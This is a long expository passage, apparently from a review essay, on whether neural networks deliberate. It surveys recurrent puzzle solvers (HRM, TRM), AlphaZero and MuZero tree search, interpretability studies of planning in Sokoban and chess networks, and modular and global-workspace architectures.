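Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, brought this line of work to a much wider audience. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has 27 million weights, a tiny number beside a large language model. It consists of two recurrent modules that run at different speeds. If a is the state of the fast module, b the state of the slow one and x the puzzle, then

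a ← f(a, b, x) at every step

b ← g(b, a) after every T steps

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, based the design on brain areas that work at different timescales. In their account, the slow module does abstract planning while the fast one handles the details. They also give a more practical reason for the design, which is that an ordinary recurrent network may settle into a stable state so early that its remaining steps do nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow module changes the conditions for the fast one, which then has to settle into a new state.

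HRM runs both modules inside an outer loop of up to 16 passes. After each pass, the network proposes a complete answer and carries its hidden states over to the next pass. During training, the algorithm compares each proposed answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights before the next pass. A halting unit learns to predict whether the current answer is correct, which ties stopping more closely to the quality of the answer than a penalty per step does. But Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that HRM stops early only during training, to save time, and always runs all 16 passes at test time.

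HRM learned from about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, although researchers created more from these by relabelling digits and rotating grids. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) puts the resulting Sudoku training set at about a million grids. HRM solved 55% of very hard Sudokus and about 75% of 30×30 mazes. Wang and colleagues report that language models writing a chain of thought solved none of these puzzles. Their claim of "near-perfect" Sudoku accuracy refers to a fuller version of the dataset.

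HRM attracted the most attention for its result on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the first version, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Newer language models score far higher than either.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested HRM on tasks that were not public. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the harder second version. The researchers also replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM, and the two were equal with a single pass of the outer loop. The division into a slow planner and a fast worker therefore contributed little on this benchmark.

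The outer loop contributed much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. But the extra passes helped mostly during training, and less at test time. A network trained with 16 passes but run with only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass. Training the network to improve its earlier answers seems to have made even its first answer better. HRM's success on ARC-AGI is therefore weaker evidence for the value of running longer than it first appears.

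Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, took the simplification further. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, replaces both modules with a single network of two layers. It keeps a current answer y and a working state z, and repeats two operations:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

It does this three times per pass, again for up to 16 passes. She argues that HRM's slow state held its current answer and its fast state held its intermediate work, so no hierarchy is needed. The two states do have to be separate, however. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), TRM lost 15.5 points on Sudoku when a single state had to hold both the answer and the intermediate work.

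| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 5–7 million |
| Hard Sudokus | 55% | 87% |
| 30×30 mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

The largest gain came from a change in training. To save memory, Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights using only the last update of each module, which is justified if the states have reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the states were usually still changing. TRM instead trains through a whole round of updates. When she trained it using only the last updates, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, almost the same as HRM's. In a separate test, reducing the number of updates per pass lowered the score from 87.4% to 73.7%. Repeated steps therefore help, at least on Sudoku, provided that training properly accounts for them.

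### Settling on a wrong answer

A network can also settle too soon. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM has several fixed points for the same puzzle, some of them wrong. In Sudoku, a wrong fixed point could be a full grid with two fives in one row, which further steps no longer change. HRM tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting state, and the paper describes this as guessing. This behavior is also the opposite of path independence, because a different starting state could lead to a different answer.

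Extra iterations cannot help a network that has settled in this way. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that more computation is useful only if it corrects errors, because it may equally well make them stable. Much recent work aims to make only correct answers attractors, which are states that draw nearby states towards them. *Solve the Loop* (2026) trains a network directly to find a fixed point. With 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, the network solves 91.4% of the hard Sudokus and 93.1% of the mazes, better than TRM on both. During training, the number of iterations it needs soon drops to the minimum allowed, so its advantage does not seem to come from running for longer.

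Another remedy is to add random noise, which can knock the network out of a wrong attractor. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) explains that this may be necessary because HRM and TRM contain no randomness, so they follow only one path from a given start and have little opportunity to explore other solutions. This is a weakness if deliberation requires comparing alternatives. Noise allows a user to run the network several times and collect different answers, but something else then has to choose among them.

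Researchers have also tried stopping a network when its state settles. *Energy-Based Reasoners* describes a model called FPRM that uses this convergence check to adapt its computation to the difficulty of a problem. The network can therefore partly control how long it runs, but the rule would stop it just as readily at a wrong fixed point as at a right one. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) accordingly separates three questions that cannot be answered from accuracy alone: whether the solution is complete, whether the hidden state is still moving, and whether a small disturbance would die out. It finds that when a solution is complete, the state resists disturbances in some directions more than in others.

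### One learned method per task

In these experiments, networks extrapolate only from smaller to larger, or easier to harder, problems of the same kind. Bansal and colleagues trained separate networks for mazes and prefix sums, so the network that can solve an 801×801 maze cannot compute a prefix sum. The puzzle solvers of 2025 are similarly specialized. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) had to use one set of HRM weights for Sudoku, another for mazes and a third for ARC-AGI.

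Even on ARC-AGI, where one set of weights handles hundreds of different rules, HRM learns the rules during training and only applies them in its 16 passes. A person facing a new ARC puzzle works out the rule from example grids. HRM sees those examples only during training, when it learns which rule belongs to which puzzle identifier. When it answers, it receives just the new grid and the identifier, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier is new. This is not cheating, because the answers to the test grids are kept out of training.

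TRM depends on identifiers just as heavily. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced the correct identifier with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell to zero. It also found that almost 11 points of TRM's score came from running 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote. ARC Prize found that HRM's score fell by about ten points, from 41, when it was trained only on the examples from the evaluation tasks. Most of HRM's performance therefore came from training on examples of the tasks on which it was tested, with relatively little transfer from other puzzles.

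Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that earlier versions of HRM read the examples directly, and that this worked well on larger datasets of the same kind. They said the identifiers were better only because ARC has so few puzzles. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments, so a recurrent network of this kind might still be able to infer new rules as it runs.

Using a single learned method does not rule out deliberation. Someone working out 17 × 24, Kahneman's example of slow thinking, also follows a fixed procedure. But the person first has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication, and can switch methods if one isn't working. For the maze and Sudoku networks, researchers choose the method when they load the weights, and for HRM on ARC-AGI they choose it when they supply the identifier.

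## Do networks compare alternatives, or must search be built in?

Search does not have to be built in. At least one network has learned on its own to represent two routes in its hidden state, where one suppresses the other. But that network is small and plays only one puzzle game, and its comparison is cruder than the one in programs such as AlphaZero, which use a hand-written search procedure. In larger networks, researchers have found good evidence that the networks represent future moves or words, but much weaker evidence that they compare them.

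### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a policy (a probability for each possible move) and a value (an estimate of how the game will end). An ordinary program then uses both to search a tree of positions connected by moves.

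The program runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the program has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, the program adds it to the tree, and the new value goes into the average for every move that led there. At each position along the way, the program follows the move with the highest score:

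score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the network's policy, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have led to good results in the search so far. The second favours moves with a high probability but few simulations, and it shrinks as n grows. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version in which c starts at about 1.25 and has risen only to 1.29 after 800 simulations.

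Suppose the program has run 16 simulations on a chess position with three plausible moves, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win:

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Bishop | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pawn | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The network ranked the knight first, but the next simulation tries the bishop. If that simulation reaches a position that the network values at 0.85, the bishop's average rises to (5 × 0.55 + 0.85) / 6 = 0.60. The bishop's score is now 0.82 and the knight's is 0.78, so the search tries the bishop again. If the three averages then stayed the same, the bishop would have about 607 visits after 800 simulations, the knight 185 and the pawn 8. In a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it would play the bishop.

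The program clearly shows two of the marks of deliberation. It compares alternatives, and it gives up its first preference when the results favor another. It also uses each result to decide where to look next, unlike a system that samples several complete answers and takes a vote. But it does not decide how long to search. During training it runs 800 simulations for every move, even if only one move makes sense.

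In a 100-game match with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Both programs played better with more thinking time, but AlphaZero improved more. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero benefits from averaging its network's evaluations over many positions, because the errors tend to cancel out. Stockfish's search instead assumes that each side always plays its best move, so one badly misjudged position can determine which move it chooses.

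### Learning the rules, and learning from the search

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to know what position a move leads to. MuZero, the system that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, learns a substitute for them. It uses three learned functions:

s₀ = h(observations)

r, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

p, v = f(sₖ)

The function h turns the board or screen into a hidden state s₀. The function g takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move a, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward r. The function f then gives the policy p and the value v. To examine the bishop move and a reply to it, the program applies g twice, so g works as a recurrent network whose inputs are imagined moves.

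MuZero is trained only to predict policy, value and reward, so its hidden state need not reproduce the board and can omit anything irrelevant to the choice. MuZero checks which moves are legal only in the actual position. Deeper in the search tree, it relies on the network having learned not to suggest moves that never occur.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games. In Go, it trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, yet it played better with up to 10 seconds, and it did as well as a search that had the true rules. On 57 Atari video games, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the learned model is probably less accurate for these games, and comparing more alternatives helps little when the model predicts their outcomes poorly.

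The search can also train the network. Anthony, Tian and Barber called this expert iteration in their 2017 paper *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow search improves on the fast network's output, the network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then guides the next search. They applied the method to the board game Hex, and Silver and colleagues report that it improved on the best existing programs.

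AlphaZero trains in a similar way. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, its training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, and π is each move's share of the visits. The sum runs over all the moves. In the example above, the policy gave the bishop a probability of 0.3, but the search gave it 76% of the visits. Training therefore raises the bishop's probability, and after enough similar positions the network may recommend such a move immediately.

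On Atari games, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which is equivalent to following the policy without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy had learned to capture the benefits of search. Search compared the alternatives during training, and the network now reproduces the results. A good decision is therefore weak evidence that the system compared alternatives when making it.

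### A puzzle agent with no planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and its layers update each square mainly from its neighbours. In the main version, three layers run three times before each move, and the hidden state carries over from one move to the next.

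After a billion steps of training, this agent solved 99% of new levels. An agent with a built-in procedure for imagining future moves solved 84%, and a network that copies the structure of a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. But on the hardest levels, a hand-written tree search guided by a small version of the agent solved 94% in 10 hours, while a larger version of the agent solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

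Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour and, among other tests, checked whether extra time helps. They stopped the trained agent from moving for up to 10 steps at the start of each level, so it could only update its hidden state. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A network without the board-like layout did not improve.

We would expect this if the agent were working out a plan, but there are other explanations. For example, the hidden state starts out blank, so even a network without a plan might need a few steps to process the board.

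### What researchers found in the hidden state

Looking inside the network can support three claims. The first is that the network represents a future move, which researchers can show by decoding the move from the hidden state. The second is that this representation helps cause the present move. To show this, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes, because the network could represent a future move without using it. The third is that the network compares several candidate plans. Showing that one plan controls behaviour does not establish this, because the network may have formed only that plan.

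Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for the agent's future moves. A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes predictions from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These decoded plans became steadily more accurate during five extra steps before the first move.

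Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans by adding patterns to the hidden state. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. On the squares of the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never", and at the start of the long route, they added the pattern for moving that way. The agent switched to the longer walking route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When the choice was between routes for a box, it switched in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size caused a switch in at most 34%.

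These levels were simple, and the researchers repeated the "never" part of the change at every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the direction that the network represented for a box had the intended effect on the agent's move in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked.

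The result for the agent's own path was very different. A probe could predict the path fairly well, but changing the network's representation of it had the intended effect only 7% of the time. Decoding a representation is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of the gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the earlier probes had relied partly on numbers that merely correlate with the plan. They also point out that the represented path of the agent matters only when the agent is not pushing a box.

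Taufeeque and colleagues didn't need probes because many of the network's numbers have a simple meaning. The network has 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each of its three layers. One, for example, is high on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Paths are stored in 59 of the 96. When they erased what these 59 had carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because there are more path numbers, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, and the success rate still fell by 41.3%.

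There is therefore good evidence that this network's planned future moves help cause its present one. Bush and colleagues also found that, during training, the plans became decodable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra steps. This makes it more likely that the extra steps help by improving the plan.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent can also get more computation before an important push, without help from researchers, by making harmless moves first. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. It always does the same amount of computation per move, and has no halting unit of the kind that Graves and Banino used.

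Taufeeque and colleagues tested in 2024 whether these circles were accidents. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake does the most damage. The decoded plans were less accurate at the start of a circle than at comparable moments, and they improved about 60% faster during it. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these agents replaced many of the circles with waiting.

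This is better evidence that the agent controls how long it deliberates than an improvement when an experimenter gives it extra time. The agent tends to delay when its plan is poor, which is when delay is most useful. However, it could simply have learned to pace on confusing boards without internally checking its plan, and the experiments do not rule this out.

### Does the agent weigh one route against another?

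The agent can drop a plan. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, it first plans to push a box along a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then switches to a longer one. In another, it changes which box will go to which target. They interpret these cases as the agent evaluating its plans, but these are selected examples, and they do not measure how often the agent changes its plans.

The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues describes a mechanism that could produce such changes. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets, and extends them a few squares at a time until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path that hits an obstacle and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. This is a form of backtracking, although no part of the network has to detect that the plan has failed. The researchers found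 the same kinds of connections in four other networks they trained separately. They also used their account to improve the agent by multiplying the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, which enabled an agent trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

To see how the network chooses between routes, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes appeared in the hidden state at first. On the box's square, the numbers for the two directions suppressed each other, and within about two steps the one that started slightly stronger eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This shows that the network can hold two candidate routes at once and that it uses these connections to select one.

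Taufeeque and colleagues had been more sceptical in 2024, concluding with low confidence that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. At the time, they had found no sign that the network represented two plans at once, and no number that stood for a plan's value. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which a standard search program had to examine more positions.

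The later findings overturn only part of this. The network does represent two plans at once, and a path's strength works somewhat like a value, since targets strengthen paths and obstacles weaken them. But the strength does not reflect the path's length, even though the agent loses more points on longer paths. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. Similarly, the driver at the flooded bridge would often choose well if she took whichever route she finished tracing on the map first, even though she hadn't compared the arrival times.

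I would count this as a weak form of comparing alternatives, because facts that matter to the choice, such as whether a route is blocked, affect which route survives. It also resembles De Neys's model of human reasoning, in which intuitions of different strengths compete, so a requirement that excluded it completely might exclude some human decisions too.

### Chess moves and rhymes without recurrence

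A network may not need recurrence to plan. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, and researchers have looked for similar signs in chess networks that choose a move in one forward pass.

Strong play does not by itself show that a network compares alternatives. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions, and it plays without any search program at a level that arguably approaches a grandmaster's. But Stockfish searched to produce those evaluations, so the network may have learned to reproduce the results of comparisons it never makes itself. It may also rely on many rules of thumb. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues in which networks did arithmetic with such rules rather than a general method.

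More direct evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the network that recommends moves, a transformer that treats each square of the board like a token. They found that in certain positions the network represents good moves further ahead, and that its immediate choice depends on these representations. This supports the first two claims, that the network represents future moves and that they affect the present one, but only for some positions.

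Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to positions up to seven moves ahead and reported evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, although how it looks ahead varies greatly between positions. This evidence is the closest the chess research comes to showing that a network compares alternatives within a single forward pass. To match the Sokoban result, researchers would also have to find what selects between the sequences and show that removing it leaves the choice unsettled.

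*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that even when Leela looks ahead successfully, its learned priors, which are general tendencies to favour some moves over others, can override the result. A network could then represent a good continuation and still output a different move. This would fail the fifth mark, since the network would have a reason available and not act on it.

Language models can also prepare for words they have not reached yet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its hidden state contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". The line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a different line that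 ended in "habit". The planned word therefore influenced the words before it.

The two rhymes were present together, but this is weaker evidence of comparison than the two routes in Sokoban. A language model always spreads its probability over many next tokens, so finding more than one candidate is not surprising. The experiment shows that "habit" was available as a replacement for "rabbit", but not whether the model had weighed the two against each other. Explanations of this kind also apply only to the particular prompt, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, while an analysis of a network's weights, like theirs for Sokoban, applies to every input.

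## Does dividing a network into modules produce deliberation?

Dividing a network into modules does not by itself produce deliberation. Modules can supply some of what deliberation needs, such as steps that the network can reuse in a new order or a memory for intermediate results. But in the designs that generalise best, people decide how the modules connect, and modules trained together often fail to specialise. Researchers have also found something like a shared workspace, which is the idea behind several modular designs, in a language model that was not divided into modules.

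One argument for dividing a network into modules is that the modules can be recombined. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021), Bengio argued that people cope with unfamiliar situations by combining familiar pieces of knowledge in new ways. He therefore favoured networks whose neurons connect densely within a module and sparsely between modules.

The other argument is that a narrow channel between modules forces the network to select what to pass on. This argument comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A few items at a time enter a workspace of limited capacity, where every process can use them. When the driver sees that her bridge is under water, for example, that fact has to reach the processes that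 recall other routes, estimate times and produce speech.

### A new network for every question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Module Networks*, built a system that assembles a different network for each question about an image. Suppose the question is whether there is a red shape above a circle. A grammar program analyses the sentence and produces a layout, which connects small networks as follows:

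1. A "circle" module marks the places in the image that contain circles.
2. An "above" module moves the marked area upwards.
3. A "red" module marks the places that contain something red.
4. An "and" module keeps the places that both maps have marked.
5. A final module turns the remaining map into "yes" or "no".

The "red" module uses the same weights for every question that mentions red. Training adjusts all the modules in a layout together, using only the correct answer to the question, without labels for what the "red" module should mark. On artificial images of coloured shapes, the system answered about 90% of questions correctly. An undivided network scored about 65%, hardly better than always giving the more common answer.

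The layout matters as much as the modules. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau et al., 2019) tested whether networks could tell if one letter or digit stood in some relation to another, such as to its left. In the hardest version, each first character appeared with only one partner during training, and the test used all the other pairs. Modules arranged in a tree, which locates the two characters separately and then relates them, handled the new pairs almost perfectly, while modules in a chain generalised poorly. Networks that had to learn their own layouts often settled on unsuitable ones.

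Some steps in these systems depend on earlier ones, since the "above" module needs the map of circles. But the grammar program sets the steps before the network processes the image, and the network cannot try another layout if the first one fails.

### A controller with a memory

The differentiable neural computer, which Graves, Wayne and colleagues introduced in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), separates processing from storage. A recurrent network, the controller, reads and writes a table of vectors. To look something up, it produces a key k, and the system gives each row Mᵢ of the table a weight:

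wᵢ = exp(β × sim(k, Mᵢ)) / Σ exp(β × sim(k, Mⱼ))

Here sim measures how similar the key is to a row, β sets how sharply the system favours the best match, and the sum runs over all rows. The controller receives the weighted average of the rows. If three rows have similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and β is 5, their weights are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the controller gets mostly the first row. Small changes in the key change the result smoothly, so training can improve the lookups gradually. The system also tracks which rows are free and records the order in which it filled rows, so the controller can step through a stored list.

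Graves, Wayne and colleagues trained the system on random networks of points and then gave it the London Underground as a list of connections. When following routes through such networks, it reached 98.8% accuracy on the last and hardest stage of training, while an ordinary recurrent network never got past 37% on the first stage. In a block-moving puzzle, the researchers could predict the system's first moves from what it had written to memory before it moved anything.

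This is fairly good evidence of dependent steps and of a stored plan, and it fits Evans and Stanovich's view that reflective thinking relies on working memory. It is weaker evidence that a separate memory is necessary, because the Universal Transformer, which has no such memory, later answered the same short-story questions far more accurately than this system, which had an error of 3.8%.

### Competing for access

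In the designs so far, every module in use gets its input automatically. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) made modules compete for input. Each module is a small recurrent network with its own hidden state. At every step, each module divides its attention between the new input and a blank input of zeros. The modules that give the most attention to the new input become active, up to a fixed number.

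Suppose a network has six modules, only three can be active at once, and the modules' attention to the real input is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The three with the highest attention update their hidden states and can read from the other modules, while the other three keep their hidden states unchanged. An idle module can therefore retain information while the rest of the network processes new input.

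Dividing a network into modules helps it retain information over long gaps. In one task, a network reads a series of digits, waits through a blank stretch and then reproduces them. After training with gaps of 50 steps, the modular network could still reproduce the digits after gaps of 200, but an ordinary recurrent network could not. The modular network also did better on images at a higher resolution than those in training, although its accuracy also fell steeply.

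A later design comes closer to Baars's theory. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues replaced the direct links between modules with a small set of shared memory slots. At each step, the modules compete to write to the slots, the few with the highest attention scores succeed, and then every module reads the result. With 20 modules, direct communication needs 380 one-way links, while a workspace needs 20 for writing and 20 for reading. In several tasks that depend on relations between objects, such as judging whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle, networks with the workspace learned better than networks in which every part could attend to every other.

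The competition can select information without comparing options. If the driver's ferry route displaces her northern route from the workspace, she may have weighed the two, or the ferry route may simply have produced a stronger signal. Neither of Goyal's papers shows modules producing rival answers and the workspace selecting the better supported one. The length of the input or the number of layers also determines the number of steps, so the network does not control how long it continues.

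### Do the modules take on separate jobs?

A network's architecture diagram is a poor guide to what each module will learn. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* using data generated from known rules, so they knew the ideal division of labour. Networks did best when the researchers assigned the rules to specific modules. Networks that had to learn the assignment did worse because some modules went almost unused and others took on overlapping jobs.

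Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, likewise found that separating parts of a network does not guarantee that the parts do different things. In their small networks, specialisation appeared only when the task had separable features, and mostly when resources were scarce. Even with hand-designed modules for image questions, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) found that the modules' intermediate outputs often differed from what their names implied, unless training also rewarded the intermediate results. ARC Prize replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's planner and worker with one ordinary transformer, with little loss of performance, which also suggests that separate modules do not necessarily take on distinct roles.

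Laurence Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a very small network with a module called "deliberation". The network predicts how people respond to the 64 classic syllogisms, pairs of premises such as "all A are B" and "no B are C". For each pair, it predicts the share of people who choose each of eight conclusions or say that nothing follows. An intuition path with four hidden units and a deliberation path with five internal "states" both receive the premises and make separate predictions. A learned gate sets how much each of the five states contributes.

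On syllogisms left out of training, the correlation with human responses was 0.73 for the intuition path and 0.82 for the deliberation path. The deliberation path improved most at predicting when people say that nothing follows, where the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.71. The five states differed in importance. In one run, removing the most active state cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing another changed nothing. In each of five further runs, one to three states never had the largest weight for any syllogism.

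The deliberation path's advantage might come from its size as well as its design, since it has 470 weights and the intuition path has 165. An ordinary network with 2,505 weights scored 0.71, not a statistically significant difference from the deliberation path. More importantly, the deliberation path computes its prediction in a single pass and does not receive the intuition path's answer as input, so it cannot revise that answer. Anthony says that the label is only an analogy and that the network does not search for counterexamples. A better score also means that the network's predictions match people's responses more closely, including their mistakes, and those responses may themselves be intuitive.

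### Two plans for a whole mind

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture with an explicit deliberate mode. It has six main modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predicted states. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

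In Mode 1, the system goes straight from perception to action. In Mode 2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁ and so on, and the world model predicts each state from the one before:

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

The cost module scores every predicted state, and the actor changes the actions to reduce the total:

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

It repeats this until it has a good plan, carries out the first action or two, and looks again. For the driver, the world model would predict arriving at the landing at ten past six, the cost module would give that a bad score because the ferry would have left, and the actor would try another plan. The system can then train its fast mode to imitate the results of its slow mode, much as AlphaZero's network learns from search. LeCun also suggests that the system has only one world model, which the configurator sets up for the task at hand. If so, the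 system could deliberate about only one thing at a time.

As described, Mode 2 has dependent steps, comparison and revision. But the proposal reports no experiments, and it leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into parts or decide when deliberation is worthwhile. A partial test came in 2025, when Assran and colleagues at Meta used a world model, V-JEPA 2, to control robot arms. After training on about 62 hours of robot video, the system moved objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It did this by simulating many action sequences and choosing those that ended nearest to a picture of the goal. For longer tasks, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, a job LeCun assigns to the configurator and the higher levels of planning.

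In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner draws on the history of philosophy to defend a similar design, which he calls a domain-general modular architecture. Its modules correspond to the faculties that empiricist philosophers described, including perception, memory, imagination, attention and empathy. Each module can deal with many subjects, whereas "modular" usually suggests parts that each deal with one, such as faces or grammar. The same memory can store faces, routes or arguments, and knowledge of particular subjects has to come from experience. Buckner argues that existing networks already model some of these faculties in part, and that rational decisions become possible when the faculties work together. Imagination would let a system consider an outcome before it acts.

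Buckner's opponents are mainly nativists, who think that minds need built-in knowledge of particular subjects or built-in rules for combining symbols. Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that AlphaZero's success depended on structure its designers supplied, notably tree search, so it could not show that general learning is enough. Buckner can reply that empiricists from Locke onwards denied innate ideas but not innate faculties. This answers the charge that he is inconsistent, but the dispute then becomes partly about where a general faculty ends and built-in knowledge begins.

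Jerry Fodor raised an older objection in *Hume Variations* (2003), where he complained that Hume used the imagination to do whatever his theory of association could not, without explaining how the imagination did so. Buckner points to networks that generate new images as evidence that a learned system can recombine what it has seen. They are a reasonable answer to doubts about imagination in general, but being able to generate an image of a ferry crossing does not enable a network to determine when to generate one or how to use it. Buckner accepts that adding faculties creates problems of control, and he looks to attention for part of the solution. Until someone builds the whole system, his account is better read as a hypothesis about what deliberation needs than as evidence that modules provide it.

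### A workspace that nobody designed

Standard language models have no separate memory and no modules that compete for access to one. But in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a small part of the hidden state that works somewhat like Baars's workspace. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

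Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks which words a hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later. If a slight change to the hidden state h at some layer changes the final layer's output, calculus gives the size and direction of the effect as a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They averaged these tables over 1,000 texts to get a table J, which leaves general tendencies and removes most of what is peculiar to one text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

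scores = W × J × h

where W is the table that the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into word scores. Each word has a corresponding direction in the hidden state, and the J-space consists of the combinations of a few such directions. At most about 25 are usually active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden state.

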